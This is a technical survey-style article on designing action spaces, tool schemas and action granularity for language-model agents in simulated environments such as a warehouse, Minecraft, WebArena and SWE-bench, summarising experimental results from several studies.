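# Designing action spaces and tool APIs for language-model agents in simulated environments

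## How a language model acts in a simulated environment

A language model is a program that continues text, so on its own it can describe an action but not carry one out. A language-model agent combines a model with software, called the *harness*, that turns some of the model's text into operations on an outside system and returns the results as text. In a simulated environment, such as a game, a copy of a shopping website, a drawing board or an artificial town, the outside system is a program that tracks the state of the environment and computes the effect of each operation. The agent can change the simulated world only through the operations its designers expose. Everything it can do there makes up its *action space*.

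In their survey of agent systems, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a model plus a harness. They treat an action the model writes as a proposal, which the harness must validate and then dispatch, repair or reject. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) also include the environment and the person or institution that delegates the task. They attribute a test score to this whole configuration, because changing the available commands can change the outcome even when the model's weights stay fixed.

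### A simulated warehouse

Take a simulated warehouse with 40 items and 12 shelves, whose simulator executes three operations:

- `count_stock(item)` reports how many units of an item each shelf holds, and changes nothing.
- `move_item(item, from_shelf, to_shelf, quantity)` carries units of an item from one shelf to another.
- `ship_order(order_id)` takes an order's goods off the shelves and marks the order as shipped.

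These are the warehouse's *native actions*, the operations that the simulator executes, whatever form the agent's request took. The three names cover many distinct actions. `move_item` alone has 40 × 12 × 11 = 5,280 combinations of an item and two different shelves, not counting different quantities.

*Tools* describe these operations to the model. A tool is a named function, with a description and arguments, that can be run at the model's request. The *tool schema* declares all the available tools. The declaration of `move_item` below is written in JSON, a common text format for structured data. It follows the format in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open standard for programs to offer tools to models.

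```json
{
  "name": "move_item",
  "description": "Move units of one item between two shelves. Fails if from_shelf holds too few units.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "item": {"type": "string"},
      "from_shelf": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 12},
      "to_shelf": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 12},
      "quantity": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1}
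    },
    "required": ["item", "from_shelf", "to_shelf", "quantity"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The description is ordinary prose for the model to read. The `inputSchema` uses JSON Schema, a standard vocabulary for stating which fields an object must have and which values each field may take. Other vendors use the same anatomy under slightly different names: the field is `input_schema` in Anthropic's interface and `parameters` in OpenAI's. A call that fits the declaration names the tool and fills in its arguments:

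```json
{
  "name": "move_item",
  "arguments": {"item": "desk_lamp", "from_shelf": 3, "to_shelf": 7, "quantity": 5}
}
```

The simulator moves the lamps, and a result comes back:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Moved 5 desk_lamp. Shelf 3 now holds 1, shelf 7 holds 5."}],
  "isError": false
}
```

The `isError` field shows whether an operation failed. A tool may also declare an `outputSchema` and return its result as typed data alongside the text.

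### One turn, step by step

Suppose the task is to put five desk lamps on shelf 7, and an earlier `count_stock` call returned a count of six lamps on shelf 3. The harness begins the next turn by assembling the text that the model will read: the task, the tool schema, and the calls and results so far. The model therefore receives its action space as text. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, function definitions go into the system message, the standing instructions at the head of the model's input, in a syntax the model was trained on. They take up context and are billed like any other input. Anthropic's *Define tools* gives the template for Anthropic's models, which puts formatting instructions first, then the tool definitions, then whatever the developer wrote.

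The model continues that text one token, or word fragment, at a time. Its output contains the call and may also include commentary. The harness extracts the call and tries to read it as an action. *DORA Explorer* (2026) writes this step as $a_t = \psi(y_t)$, where the function $\psi$ maps the generated tokens $y_t$ to an executable action $a_t$, and marks output as invalid if it does not parse or is infeasible.

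Several checks can follow. The tool must exist, the arguments must have the declared types, and the action must be legal in the current state, which here means that shelf 3 holds five lamps. The operator may also have added a rule, such as a ban on moving more than 20 units at once. *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (2026) describes such a rule as a gate, a function that either passes an action through or replaces it with an empty symbol before execution. The harness in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) likewise stops a refused action before it reaches the machine.

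Nothing happens in the warehouse until the simulator executes the native action. The simulator then updates its records and produces an *observation*, which is whatever the environment returns to the agent, including error messages. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the application runs the operation, and the model receives only the schema beforehand and the result afterwards. The harness then adds the call and its result to the record and sends the extended record back to the model.

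The loop continues until the model replies in plain text, with no tool call, or reaches a limit. The lamp task takes three replies: a tool call to count, a tool call to move, and a plain-text report that the task is complete. Only the move changes the warehouse. Some harnesses accept a whole program instead of a single call, and some simulations accept free prose and have another model decide its effect, but the cycle of text, execution and observation stays the same.

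### States, actions, observations and transitions

The usual mathematical model of this loop is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (Hartmann and Koller, 2024) defines a task as a POMDP together with a starting state and a goal.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| $s_t \in S$ | the state: everything true of the environment at step $t$ | units of each item on each shelf, and the status of each order |
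| $a_t \in A$ | a native action | moving five lamps from shelf 3 to shelf 7 |
| $T$ | the transition rule, which gives the next state | five fewer lamps on shelf 3, five more on shelf 7 |
| $o_t \in O$ | an observation | the message that reports the move |
| $\Omega$ | the observation rule, which gives what the environment returns | `count_stock` reveals one item's stock and no other |
| $G$ | the goal | five lamps on shelf 7 |

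Hartmann and Koller use a transition rule without chance, $T: S \times A \to S$. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, allow for it, and the next state then follows a probability distribution:

$$s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} \sim \Omega(\cdot \mid s_{t+1}, a_t).$$

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent never receives the state itself. The warehouse state contains 40 × 12 = 480 stock figures, and one call to `count_stock` returns twelve of them. The gap between the state and what the agent observes is much wider in larger environments. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) describes an agent in a company's digital workspace, which might update a customer record and get back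 the new record or an error. The full state of that workspace is too large to fit in a model's context, and access rules hide much of it anyway.

An agent in this position has to act on its history, $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. Its *policy* $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ gives the probability of each action after that history. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that agents in older reinforcement learning typically picked from a fixed set of discrete actions, whereas a language model's action consists mainly of generated words. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide an agent's possible outputs into text, which leaves the world unchanged, and environment actions such as `move("north")`, which either fetch information or change the state.

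The goal determines how an evaluator can check success. Hartmann and Koller distinguish goals that require a certain state of the world from goals that require an answer. An evaluator can check "put five lamps on shelf 7" by looking at the shelves, but needs a reference answer for "how many lamps are there?" because answering it doesn't change the shelves.

### The two mappings of an interface

A POMDP describes the simulator. It leaves out that a language model reads and writes text, and the harness has to bridge the difference in both directions:

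$$c_t = f(h_t), \qquad y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad a_t = d(y_t, s_t).$$

The first mapping, $f$, turns the task, the tool schema and the recorded observations into the context $c_t$ that the model reads. The second, $d$, turns the model's output $y_t$ into a native action or a refusal. *DeciCAD* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same structure for computer-aided design. Its $d$ needs the current state because an output may refer to "sketch S3", and the harness has to find that sketch in the current drawing.

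Many outputs can lead to one action. Two JSON objects with their fields in a different order both move the five lamps. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, therefore obtain the probability of a native action by adding up the probabilities of every output that decodes to it:

$$\Pr(a \mid s) = \sum_{y \,:\, d(y, s) = a} \pi(y \mid c).$$

Both mappings appear in this formula, so an agent's behaviour can change even if the model's weights do not. Mu and colleagues measured this effect by training Qwen3.5-2B, a small open-weight model, on simulated web pages from the MiniWoB++ task collection and then reversing the order of the fields in each observation. The contents of the fields, the available actions and their effects, the rewards, and the best decision in every state stayed the same, but the model's most probable action changed in 52.0% of states and its success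 rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. Reassigning the short codes that stood for the actions lowered success to between 57% and 68%, while laying out the action menu as a list made almost no difference. These results show that $f$ alone can determine whether an agent works, but a model of this size, trained under a single layout, is probably close to a worst case, and the figures should not be applied to larger general-purpose models.

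Peng and colleagues offer a way to judge whether an interface leaves a good agent enough to work with. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best total reward that any agent could still collect from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the reward from taking action $a$ first and acting as well as possible afterwards. An interface is *action-sufficient* if, in every state that can come up in the task, some output gets the best value:

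$$\max_{y} Q^*(s, d(y, s)) = V^*(s).$$

An interface need not offer every low-level operation, but at each step it must offer one that does the best available thing. It must also be *observation-sufficient*, meaning that all the states consistent with what the agent has read so far share at least one best next action. A simulated warehouse fails this condition if it returns "operation failed" both when shelf 3 is empty and when the item's name is misspelt, because the agent should look on another shelf in the first case and correct the spelling in the second.

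A particular model may do poorly even when these conditions guarantee that an ideal agent could do well. In the experiment by Mu and colleagues, both field orders carried the same information and permitted the same actions, so the two interfaces were equally sufficient, but the trained model still failed under one of them.

### One action space, many tool schemas

It is easy to take the list of tools for the action space itself. But the same native action can hide behind quite different tools, as four ways of moving the lamps show:

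| Form of the tool schema | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| one tool per operation | `move_item(item="desk_lamp", from_shelf=3, to_shelf=7, quantity=5)` |
| one tool for everything | `warehouse(operation="move_item", item="desk_lamp", from_shelf=3, to_shelf=7, quantity=5)` |
| destination in the tool's name | `move_item_to_shelf_7(item="desk_lamp", from_shelf=3, quantity=5)` |
| a transaction | one call to open the move, one for each argument, one to confirm |

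In each case the simulator executes the same operation, and the lamps end up in the same place. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this observation in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*. They wrote programs that rewrite a tool schema in nine ways, including merging, splitting and renaming tools and spreading one action over several calls. An adapter decodes every call back into native actions. Before using a rewritten schema, they replayed reference solutions through it and confirmed that these produced the same native actions and final states as the original schema.

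The study's main environment simulates twelve household, office and in-car domains, such as thermostats, calendars and robot vacuums, with 168 native operations and 2,748 requests. Nine open-weight models attempted every request under 32 equivalent schemas, and two closed models did so under 13. An attempt succeeded only if the agent executed exactly the required native actions. Success rates ranged from 0% to 97% depending on the schema, and even the two closed models varied by 32 percentage points. Some attempts failed because the model picked the right native action but wrote it in a way the schema did not allow, often by using a tool's original name after a merger had removed it.

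The open-weight models in this study had at most 35 billion parameters, and the main environment was synthetic. Liu and colleagues also rewrote the tools of four public benchmarks and found that the same kinds of schema lowered performance there, so the effect is probably not limited to their simulation. When a benchmark offers only one schema, its score combines a model's skill and its fit to that schema in a way that can't be separated.

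Other changes alter the action space itself. Removing `ship_order` reduces the number of *reachable states*, the states an agent can bring about through some sequence of calls, because the agent can no longer ship an order. Capping each move at ten units removes some actions but no reachable states, since the agent can replace one move of twenty units with two moves of ten.

### Where the approach came from, and why simulators suit it

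The terms "state" and "action" come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error inside an environment. Liu and colleagues trace their question to that field, where researchers found that removing actions, splitting them into components or chaining them together affects how efficiently an agent learns. Text games then provided environments in which a language model could act by typing commands. Hartmann and Koller's survey includes Jericho, which lets agents play text adventures such as *Zork*, and ALFWorld, which presents household tasks from a three-dimensional simulator as text.

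Zhu and Cai single out ReAct and Toolformer as early systems that connected language models to outside operations. ReAct alternated written reasoning with actions and observations, and Toolformer learned when to call a software service and how to use the reply. Commercial interfaces soon gave these calls a fixed format. Kanaries' *OpenAI Function Calling* records that OpenAI introduced function calling in June 2023, with functions described in JSON Schema. Anthropic's *Tool use (function calling)* announced a public test version in April 2024. In 2024 OpenAI also added a strict setting that makes a call's arguments follow the declared schema on supported models. Zhu and Cai cite SWE-agent, a software-repair system whose designers built commands and feedback specifically for a language model, as direct evidence that interface design affects what an agent achieves.

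Simulators make such effects measurable. An experimenter can reset the warehouse to the same starting state and run the same request under another tool schema, so that nothing else differs between the two runs. This also takes little compute. Liu and colleagues ran one model through all 2,748 requests under one schema in about five minutes of total graphics-processor time, shared among eight processors. The experimenter can also inspect the true state instead of relying on the agent's report. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*, for example, scores the final state of a run with a function the agent never sees. Mu and colleagues compiled their web tasks into finite graphs and used them to calculate the best possible decision in every state, which would be impossible for a live website.

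Mistakes in a simulated environment also do little harm. A wrong `ship_order` call only changes numbers that the next reset restores, while in a real warehouse it sends a lorry to the wrong address. This safety limits what researchers can conclude from the results. Zhu and Cai note that researchers often evaluate verification, recovery and oversight only in settings they can reset, and that a short call to a live bank or hospital system can have effects that a reset can't undo.

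## How much each action should do

*Granularity* is how much one action accomplishes. The designer of the simulated warehouse can offer `ship_order`, which takes a whole order off the shelves in one call, or can make the agent drive a forklift to each shelf and lift each box. The smallest action an interface offers is its *primitive*, and a named action that carries out a sequence of primitives is a *skill*. Granularity also divides the work between the model and the software around it, because the software has to do whatever the agent doesn't.

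### One game, six levels of action

Researchers have given models control of Minecraft, a game of digging, crafting and building with blocks, at almost every level. *OpenHA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of the first four levels below. The fifth uses Mineflayer, a JavaScript library that controls a Minecraft character. The sixth comes from MINDcraft, a platform presented in *Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham and colleagues, 2025).

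| Level | One action | What does the remaining work |
|---|---|---|
| keyboard and mouse | `move(dx='4.0', dy='-1.0')`, a small mouse movement, with the W and left Ctrl keys held down | nothing; the game applies the input for an instant |
| motion primitive | `Go forward, Turn left.` | a small neural network picks the keys and mouse movements |
| grounding action | `Mine(object='oak_log', position=[100, 200])` | a small network approaches and mines whatever is at that point on the screen |
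| language skill | `chop down trees` | a network interprets the words, finds a tree and chops it |
| library code | `await bot.pathfinder.goto(new GoalNear(x, y, z, 2))` | the library's path planner finds a route and walks it |
| ready-made command | `!givePlayer("randy", "oak_log", 4)` | hand-written code finds Randy, walks over and drops four logs |

MINDcraft has 47 such commands, plus a tool that lets the model write its own Mineflayer code for custom actions. The levels overlap, because a program can contain one dig or a whole expedition. They also differ in what the agent observes. The agents in *OpenHA* receive only the picture on the screen, while an agent that uses Mineflayer typically receives coordinates and block names as text. Scores from the two set-ups therefore can't be compared directly.

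### Why fewer steps help, and when they don't

Suppose that a task takes $k$ actions, that each succeeds with probability $p$ whatever happened before, and that a single failure ruins the task. The probabilities multiply:

$$P(\text{success}) = \underbrace{p \times p \times \cdots \times p}_{k} = p^k.$$

A task that takes sixty primitive actions, each succeeding with probability 0.99, succeeds with probability $0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$. If six skills replace those actions, each covering ten steps and succeeding with probability 0.97, the task's success probability rises to $0.97^6 \approx 0.83$. A skill that replaces $m$ primitives, each with success probability $p$, improves the task's success rate when the skill's own success probability exceeds $p^m$. For these ten-step skills, the threshold is $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$, so a skill can fail more than nine times as often as a primitive and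 still improve the success rate.

The calculation assumes that the agent never recovers from a failure. If it notices each failure and retries once, the probability that a step succeeds rises from $p$ to $1-(1-p)^2$. The sixty small steps then all succeed with probability $0.9999^{60} \approx 0.994$ and the six skills with probability $0.9991^6 \approx 0.995$, so the two designs are almost equally reliable. Coarse actions therefore help most when the agent can't undo a mistake or can't detect it.

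Nor are failures independent in practice. An agent that misreads a situation once will often misread it again, and then a retry gains little.

The formula also assumes that the coarse actions can complete the task. No sequence of "go forward" and "turn left" can select a recipe in a crafting menu, so the probability of success is zero however reliable each movement is. Such an interface is not action-sufficient, as defined in the previous section. Coarse actions can also keep the agent from reacting to events. If it learns the result of a program only when the program ends, it can't change its plan when a monster appears halfway through.

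### Five kinds of action compared

Wang and colleagues tested these effects on a large scale by training a separate agent for each kind of action on recordings of Minecraft play. Every agent started from the same vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B. The recordings contained only keyboard and mouse inputs, which the researchers relabelled by rule as motion primitives, grounding actions or language skills. The researchers also included latent actions, codes that a network learns by compressing sequences of inputs. A separate, smaller network turned the model's choice into keyboard and mouse inputs in every agent except the one that produced them directly.

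The agents attempted more than 800 tasks in worlds they had not seen, with at least three runs per task. "Embodied" tasks involve moving around and handling blocks, and menu tasks involve crafting and smelting. The table gives average success rates.

| Kind of action | Embodied | Menus | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| keyboard and mouse | 27.0% | 25.8% | 10.0% |
| motion primitives | 27.4% | 0.0% | 4.3% |
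| grounding actions | 37.1% | 6.7% | 26.5% |
| language skills | 11.3% | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| latent actions | 24.4% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| mixed training (OpenHA) | 30.1% | 32.5% | 31.9% |

No single level of action is best for every task. Among the five agents with only one kind of action, the agent with grounding actions did best at embodied and combat tasks, and the agent with keyboard and mouse actions did best in menus by a wide margin. The ranking also changes for individual tasks. The agent with language skills had the lowest average on embodied tasks, yet it chopped down trees in 95% of attempts, and the agent with motion primitives killed a sheep almost every time.

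The comparison is less controlled than it looks in the table. The keyboard-and-mouse agent was trained on 3.59 billion tokens, and the motion, grounding and skill agents on 1.58 billion each. The smaller networks also differed in design, so the low figures for language skills may be due to the network that executed them. On a subset of ten combat tasks with more than ten runs each, keyboard and mouse reached 27.1% and grounding actions 28.2%, so the large gap in combat depends on which tasks are counted. Coarser actions were clearly faster, because the large model had to write less often. The grounding agent processed 5.61 frames per second and the keyboard-and-mouse agent 1.36.

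The last row of the table shows the results for a single model that Wang and colleagues trained on motion, grounding and keyboard-and-mouse data together. It can write a coarse action as an intermediate step, then the keyboard and mouse inputs that carry it out. It had the best results in menus and combat, though grounding actions alone did better on embodied tasks. A designer who can train the agent's model therefore doesn't have to choose a single level of action.

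Later work makes the level look even less decisive. In *GROW*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) kept to keyboard and mouse and started from the same base model. They trained it first on three million recorded steps, then with reinforcement learning on eight tasks, rewarding it only for completing them. On a benchmark of more than 800 tasks in the same three groups, the agent succeeded at 59.6% of embodied tasks, 68.4% of menu tasks and 49.0% of combat tasks. The training differs too much from that of *OpenHA* to show that small actions are better. But on menu tasks left out of reinforcement learning, the agent's success rose from 21.3% before that stage to 68.2% after it with the action space unchanged, a bigger change than most of the differences between levels in the table.

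### The same question in reinforcement learning

*Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki, 2020) tested three common changes to the action spaces of video games: removing actions, replacing continuous actions with a few fixed steps, and turning combinations of buttons into single actions. Fixed steps were easier to learn than continuous control. Removing actions could make a game learnable but could also lower the best score an agent reached. Combining buttons made little difference.

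These results concern agents that begin by trying actions more or less at random, so every useless action adds to training time. A language model starts with some idea of what "mine" or "craft" will do, so there is less reason to expect a shorter list to help it as much. *OpenHA* and *GROW* both use language models and still divide mouse movement into fixed steps.

### Skills that an agent adds during play

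The granularity of an interface can change over time. Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, acted by writing JavaScript programs and saved the ones that worked in a library that later programs could call. Calling a saved program reduces the number of decisions in a task and replaces a fresh attempt with code that has already worked once. It does not make new states reachable, because the agent could already have made the same calls one by one.

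According to *OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), however, Voyager built its library from expert-written routines that its designers supplied, such as `mineBlock`, `craftItem`, `smeltItem` and `killMob`, rather than from the smallest available actions. `mineBlock` searches for matching blocks within 32 blocks of the character, including blocks behind solid rock, and then calls another function to do the walking, digging and collecting.

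Yuan and colleagues removed these routines because they regard learning as working out general skills from experience, and ready-made routines narrow what is left to learn. Their agents get `bot.dig`, which breaks one block but doesn't choose a tool, walk to the block or pick up what falls out. The agents also keep the larger actions `pathfinder.goto`, which plans routes, and `collectBlock.collect`, which gathers a small batch of blocks.

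OpenKAGE runs three agents at a time in separate copies of the same world. Each night, a model reviews the day's programs and turns successful ones into functions with parameters, which all three agents can call from the next morning. One agent wrote `staircaseClimbToSurface` on the second day. By day 30 the group had run it successfully 114 times, and agents other than its author had made 81 of the calls to it.

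The main test lasted 30 game days, with ten runs and a total of 30 agents per method. All agents used the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The milestones, in order, were diamond tools, obsidian (a rock that only a diamond pickaxe can mine) and the Nether (a separate region that players enter through an obsidian portal). The control agents had the same actions but no lasting memory or skills. Echo, another published agent, stores its successes and devises new tasks by analogy with them.

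| Method | Diamond tools | Obsidian | Nether | Deaths per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenKAGE | 24 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 16.2 |
| control | 16 of 30 | 0 | 0 | 27.9 |
| Echo, adapted | 26 of 30 | 0 | 0 | 73.6 |
| Voyager, adapted | 1 of 30 | 0 | 0 | 228.9 |

The agents can therefore make substantial progress without `mineBlock`, but the experiment doesn't show whether they do better without it, because no group kept it. Voyager was tested without its routines, and this version sometimes failed repeatedly at its fixed first task. This suggests that the original system depended a good deal on the routines, although Yuan and colleagues do not compare the two versions. Failures were also far from independent, since on average 88% of Voyager's deaths had the same cause as an earlier death of the same agent and happened within 16 blocks of it.

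The results were more mixed with other models. OpenKAGE agents obtained obsidian with all four models tested, and no control agent did. But with hy4-preview, 29 of 30 control agents made diamond tools, compared with only 13 OpenKAGE agents. It is also unclear how much the skills contributed, because OpenKAGE's agents share written advice as well as code, and no test removed the skills alone. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 94% of calls to other agents' skills ran without an error, but this figure doesn't measure whether the skills did what the caller wanted.

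*HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) stores learned skills in a neural network instead of a library of programs. A language model, Mistral 7B, picks a goal such as "collect wood", and a network with two million parameters tries to reach it through elementary actions. At first the language model can choose little more than the elementary actions. When it reaches a larger goal by chaining several calls, the small network trains on the whole sequence. A separate estimator predicts how likely the network is to reach each goal from the current situation. Each goal appears among the language model's options with roughly that probability, so new skills become available as the network masters them.

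Carta and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, by comparing an agent that had skills with one that used the same kind of language model but only elementary actions. Both agents had practised collecting wood, but not the task of collecting four pieces. The agent with skills succeeded 92% of the time with one piece and 91% with four, while the other agent fell from 80% to 7%. If collecting each piece were an independent step, the formula would predict 72% for four pieces with skills and 41% without. The agent with skills probably beat the prediction because it could call a skill again after a failure. The other agent's results varied greatly between training runs, so its averages are rough.

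Skills did not improve every result. The agent limited to elementary actions made a wooden pickaxe in 75% of attempts, compared with 47% for the agent with skills. But when the goal changed to a wooden sword, which has the same prerequisites but which neither agent had practised making, the agent with skills succeeded in 40% of attempts and the agent without them never did.

### What a score measures

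When an agent has coarse actions, its score partly reflects the code or network that executes them. For example, an agent that finds iron with `mineBlock` may not have explored at all, because the routine can locate ore through rock. The agent may still have been right to get iron next. The routine is therefore useful for testing such decisions, since it removes the distraction of searching for ore, but unsuitable for testing exploration, since it does the searching for the agent.

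MINDcraft and OpenKAGE made opposite choices because they were designed to measure different things. White and colleagues wanted to measure how well agents cooperate, so they built MINDcraft's commands to keep Mineflayer's quirks from interfering. This made problems with cooperation visible, including a drop in performance of as much as 15% when agents had to communicate detailed plans to each other. Yuan and colleagues wanted to measure how agents acquire skills, so they did not give OpenKAGE's agents a full set of commands, which would have left few skills to acquire.

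The same caution applies to scores across games. *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sets the granularity separately for each of 12 video games. Its Mario runs to the right automatically and the model only chooses one of six jump levels, whereas in *StarCraft II* the model picks from 72 actions that include training units and constructing buildings. A good result in the Mario game is evidence of well-timed jumps, but little evidence that the model can control a character in general. *VistaWise* (Fu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses a library of skills that run on mouse and keyboard inputs, and limits its comparison to agents that do not use the game's programming interface. Among those agents, it reports obtaining diamonds in 33% of attempts, against a previous best of 25%.

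An evaluator can estimate how much of an agent's score comes from the executor by giving the same skills to a simple script that calls them in a fixed order. If the script scores nearly as well as the language model, the skills account for most of the score. The evaluator can also swap the executor while keeping the model fixed, to test whether poor skills are lowering the score of a model that chooses well.

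## Which actions to offer and which to leave out

After settling how much each action does, a designer has to decide which actions to include. In *Agentic Performance at the Edge*, Wang and Woisetschläger (2026) describe a trade-off for agents that diagnose faults. A model with too few actions can't resolve ambiguities, but with too many, its runs vary more and errors build on each other. They did not vary the number of actions to test this, but other researchers have studied both problems.

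### How many actions a world needs

Most designers of simulators begin with a short list of actions and then write tasks that the list can handle. Ou, Uzunoğlu and colleagues (2025), in *WORLDAPIS*, worked in the opposite direction. They took written instructions for everyday tasks and asked which actions an agent would need to follow them. The instructions came from wikiHow, a website with more than 200,000 how-to articles, from which they sampled 1,000 in the Home and Garden category. The procedure had three steps:

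1. The researchers translated 19 articles into Python programs by hand, using basic actions such as `find`, `put` and `turn_on`. In the program for melting chocolate, for example, the agent finds a knife and calls `chop` until the chocolate is in small pieces.
2. GPT-4 read a new article, the ten most similar programs so far and an example of every known action. It then wrote a program for the article, and could invent an action if no existing one fitted.
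3. Software rejected any program that had a syntax error or skipped a step of the article. Accepted programs and their new actions joined the pool for the next article.

The number of frequently used actions levelled off after about 600 articles, at between 200 and 400 depending on how often an action had to occur to count. Ou and colleagues summarise this as more than 300. The household simulators they surveyed offered between 6 and 16 actions. Two of them, ALFRED and VirtualHome, together supported only 9 of the 50 most frequent actions.

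The number of actions depends on their granularity. Ou and colleagues avoided both large actions such as "dry the clothes" and small ones such as moving a held object by a tenth of a unit. A handful of small movements could in principle cover the same tasks. The list also contains redundant actions, because nobody ran the programs and the model sometimes added an action that could be built from existing ones. Human reviewers gave the new actions from the first 50 articles an average redundancy score of 47 out of 100. Ou and colleagues still regard 300 as a lower bound, since they sampled less than 0.5% of wikiHow. Even if half of the actions are redundant, the rest still number about nine times as many as the longest list in any of the household simulators.

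A designer can use the same method on a small scale by collecting requests, having a model write a program for each, and counting the functions it invents. In the simulated warehouse, requests about returned goods would probably produce something like `receive_return`, which no combination of `count_stock`, `move_item` and `ship_order` can replace. If existing actions can be combined to do the same thing as an invented function, that function is a candidate for a skill and doesn't indicate a missing action.

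### Removing actions from a web browser

WebArena is a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a discussion forum, a map and a code-hosting site. Its standard interface has twelve actions that imitate a person using a browser. Yang, Liu and colleagues (*AGENTOCCAM*, 2024) suspected that models trained mainly on text would handle many of these actions badly. Their agent, AgentOccam, keeps only `click`, `type` and `go_back` and adds five new actions.

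| Change | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| removed | `noop` (do nothing) | it mostly distracted the agent |
| removed | `new_tab`, `tab_focus`, `tab_close` | only a few tasks that span two sites need them |
| removed | `goto` (open an address), `go_forward` | the agent poorly remembers which address leads to which page |
| removed | `hover`, `press` (a key combination) | they require a sense of mouse and keyboard that models don't get from text |
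| removed | `scroll` | the agent scrolled aimlessly when it couldn't see a link; it now receives the whole page |
| added | `note` | the agent can record facts for later steps |
| added | `stop` | the agent can end the run with an answer |
| added | `go_home` | the agent can return to the list of sites in tasks that span several |
| added | `branch` | the agent can add a sub-plan to its written plan |
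| added | `prune` | the agent can abandon a failing sub-plan and return to an earlier one |

With GPT-4 Turbo, a plain agent completed 16.5% of the tasks and AgentOccam completed 43.1%. Not all of this 26.6-point gain comes from changing the actions, because the researchers also changed what the agent reads. They added the changes one after another and measured success after each.

| Version of the agent | Success | Gain | What changed |
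|---|---|---|---|
| plain agent | 16.5% | | |
| fewer actions, plus `note`, `stop` and `go_home` | 25.9% | 9.4 | actions |
| no scrolling, whole page shown | 31.7% | 5.8 | both |
| simpler page text | 37.1% | 5.4 | observations |
| relevant parts of earlier pages shown | 38.2% | 1.1 | observations |
| `branch` and `prune`, with history limited to the current sub-plan | 43.1% | 4.9 | both |

Changes to actions alone therefore account for 9.4 points, changes to observations alone for 6.5, and changes that affected both for 10.7. The split is approximate because the researchers tested each change only on top of the earlier ones. A different order could have given different figures.

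It is also unclear how much of the 9.4 points comes from removing actions, because the same stage added three. The plain agent never used `noop`, `go_forward`, `tab_focus` or `tab_close`, so removing them could only help by shortening the instructions. It used `goto` 511 times, about 12% of its actions, so removing that is a more likely cause. Another possible cause is that the plain agent gave up too early, since the average run grew from 6.2 to 13.3 steps.

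It is similarly unclear how much the planning actions helped. The agent used `branch` and `prune` only 81 times in 812 tasks, yet it completed about 40 more tasks than before. Either about half of the tasks in which the agent used these actions would have failed without them, or some of the gain came from the new instructions or from chance.

Removing actions may also have hurt performance slightly. Success on the 48 tasks that span several sites, which are the tasks tabs are meant for, fell from 16.7% to 12.5% in the stage that removed tabs. This is a difference of only two tasks.

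A second model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, attempted 190 of the tasks. The first stage doubled its success rate from 11.6% to 23.2%, about as large a gain as GPT-4 Turbo made on the same tasks. Removing `scroll` added only one point and the planning actions added 1.6, so the benefit of those two changes seems to depend more on the model.

AgentOccam (2024) assumes that the model cannot be trained, but notes that a trained model could probably learn to scroll. It would then read less text at each step and could use real shops that load more products only when the visitor scrolls. The Minecraft agents in the previous section did learn to use a keyboard and mouse through training.

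Many later agents don't use a browser. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated software company. Those with a command line often sent requests directly to the company's web services. The harness for software tasks in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) has fifteen tools, but a model typically uses two of them, a command line and a file editor.

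### Specialised tools or a shell

A *shell* is a program that runs typed commands, and bash is the most common one on Linux. An agent with a single tool that runs bash commands can search files, edit them and start any program on the machine. Researchers disagree about whether such an agent needs any other tools.

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) added commands for finding, viewing and editing files to an ordinary shell. They tested the commands on SWE-bench, a collection of reported problems in real Python projects. An agent solves a problem if its repair passes the project's tests. On a subset of 300 problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% with the new commands and 7.3% with the shell alone.

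This comparison overstates the benefit of the new commands, because only the agent that used them had seen a worked example. When both agents had an example, the one with the new commands scored 18.0% and the other scored 11.0%. When neither had one, they scored 16.3% and 7.3%. The interface therefore adds between seven and nine percentage points.

Some of the specialised commands made the agent perform worse. In one version, a search tool showed its matches one at a time, and the agent tended to step through all of them until it ran out of budget or context. It solved 12.0% of the problems with this tool and 15.7% with no search tool.

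The same team later released mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines whose only tool is bash. SWE-agent's *mini swe agent* reports a score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems. It also states that more capable models no longer need much of the special tooling from 2024.

The scores of 18% and 74% come from different models and different sets of problems, so the increase is weak evidence about the interface. SWE-bench's maintainers use mini-SWE-agent to compare models under equal conditions and, according to their notes on SWE-bench, don't tune the agent for higher scores. The result shows that a strong model can do well with only a shell, but the same model might do better with better tools.

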